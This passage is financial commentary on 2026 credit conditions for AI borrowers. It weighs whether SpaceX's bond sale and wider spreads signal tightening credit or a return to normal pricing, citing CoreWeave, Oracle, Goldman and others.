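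Banks and loan investors tightened terms for other AI companies, even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and some smaller companies that rent out AI chips shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). That account is an AI-assisted summary of Reuters reporting, so some details may be inaccurate.

SpaceX nevertheless sold its notes at almost exactly the yields expected on 22 October, perhaps partly because those yields already allowed for a crisis. Sellers gave that guidance a week after CoreWeave's shares lost 15% in a day, and three days after the cost of insuring Oracle's debt reached 322 basis points. Early commitments may also have largely settled the price before the sell-off. The spread over Treasuries could even have widened while the yield stayed the same, since Treasury yields often fall when investors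 sell shares.

The sale is still evidence that investors trusted SpaceX at least as much as other AI borrowers. SpaceX raised more than it had proposed in a month when weaker AI borrowers postponed deals. It would have struggled to do that without raising the yield if investors had trusted it less than the rest of the sector.

### Tighter credit or ordinary spreads

Some of the repricing could be a return to normal. According to the Bloomberg column, large technology companies could borrow more cheaply than other companies with similar ratings at the start of 2025, but had lost this advantage by that November. Papai estimates that AI spreads widened by more than 0.5 percentage points in the year to September 2026. They started from an unusually low level, however. Over the past quarter century, spreads have averaged around 1.5 points for investment-grade bonds and about 2 points for BBB bonds.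 By comparison, SpaceX's 2.26 points is ordinary for a BBB company, and the 1.06 points it paid on its five-year bonds in June looks low.

Investors also had money available. Goldman counted $4.5 trillion of uninvested capital in private markets in October and expected the argument to be about the price of risk, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*. Ren pointed out that technology companies made up only 10.5% of the American corporate bond market, against 18% for banks, so investors had room for more of their debt. Ren thought SpaceX was testing the market's limits but was not large enough to break it.

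The case that credit was tightening relies on weaker borrowers and on terms other than price. Spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, reached 998 basis points in early October, up 219 in three months. Investors in AI infrastructure were asking for faster repayment, finished projects, stronger leases and more collateral, according to Brill. The SpaceX lease has most of these features, including repayment over nineteen quarters and rent that SpaceX can't avoid. Hyperscalers were also shortening their debt, with short-maturity bonds making up 46% of their bond sales from the middle of the year, up from 30% in the first half, according to Goldman figures that Ren cites.

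Each description is accurate for different borrowers. The ordinary-spreads argument fits SpaceX and the hyperscalers, which could still raise tens of billions of dollars, though at a higher price. It doesn't fit CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which had an unusually high yield of 15%. SpaceX's spread of 2.26 points may be normal for BBB companies over many years, but it was nearly three times the average investment-grade spread of 0.8 points in October 2026.
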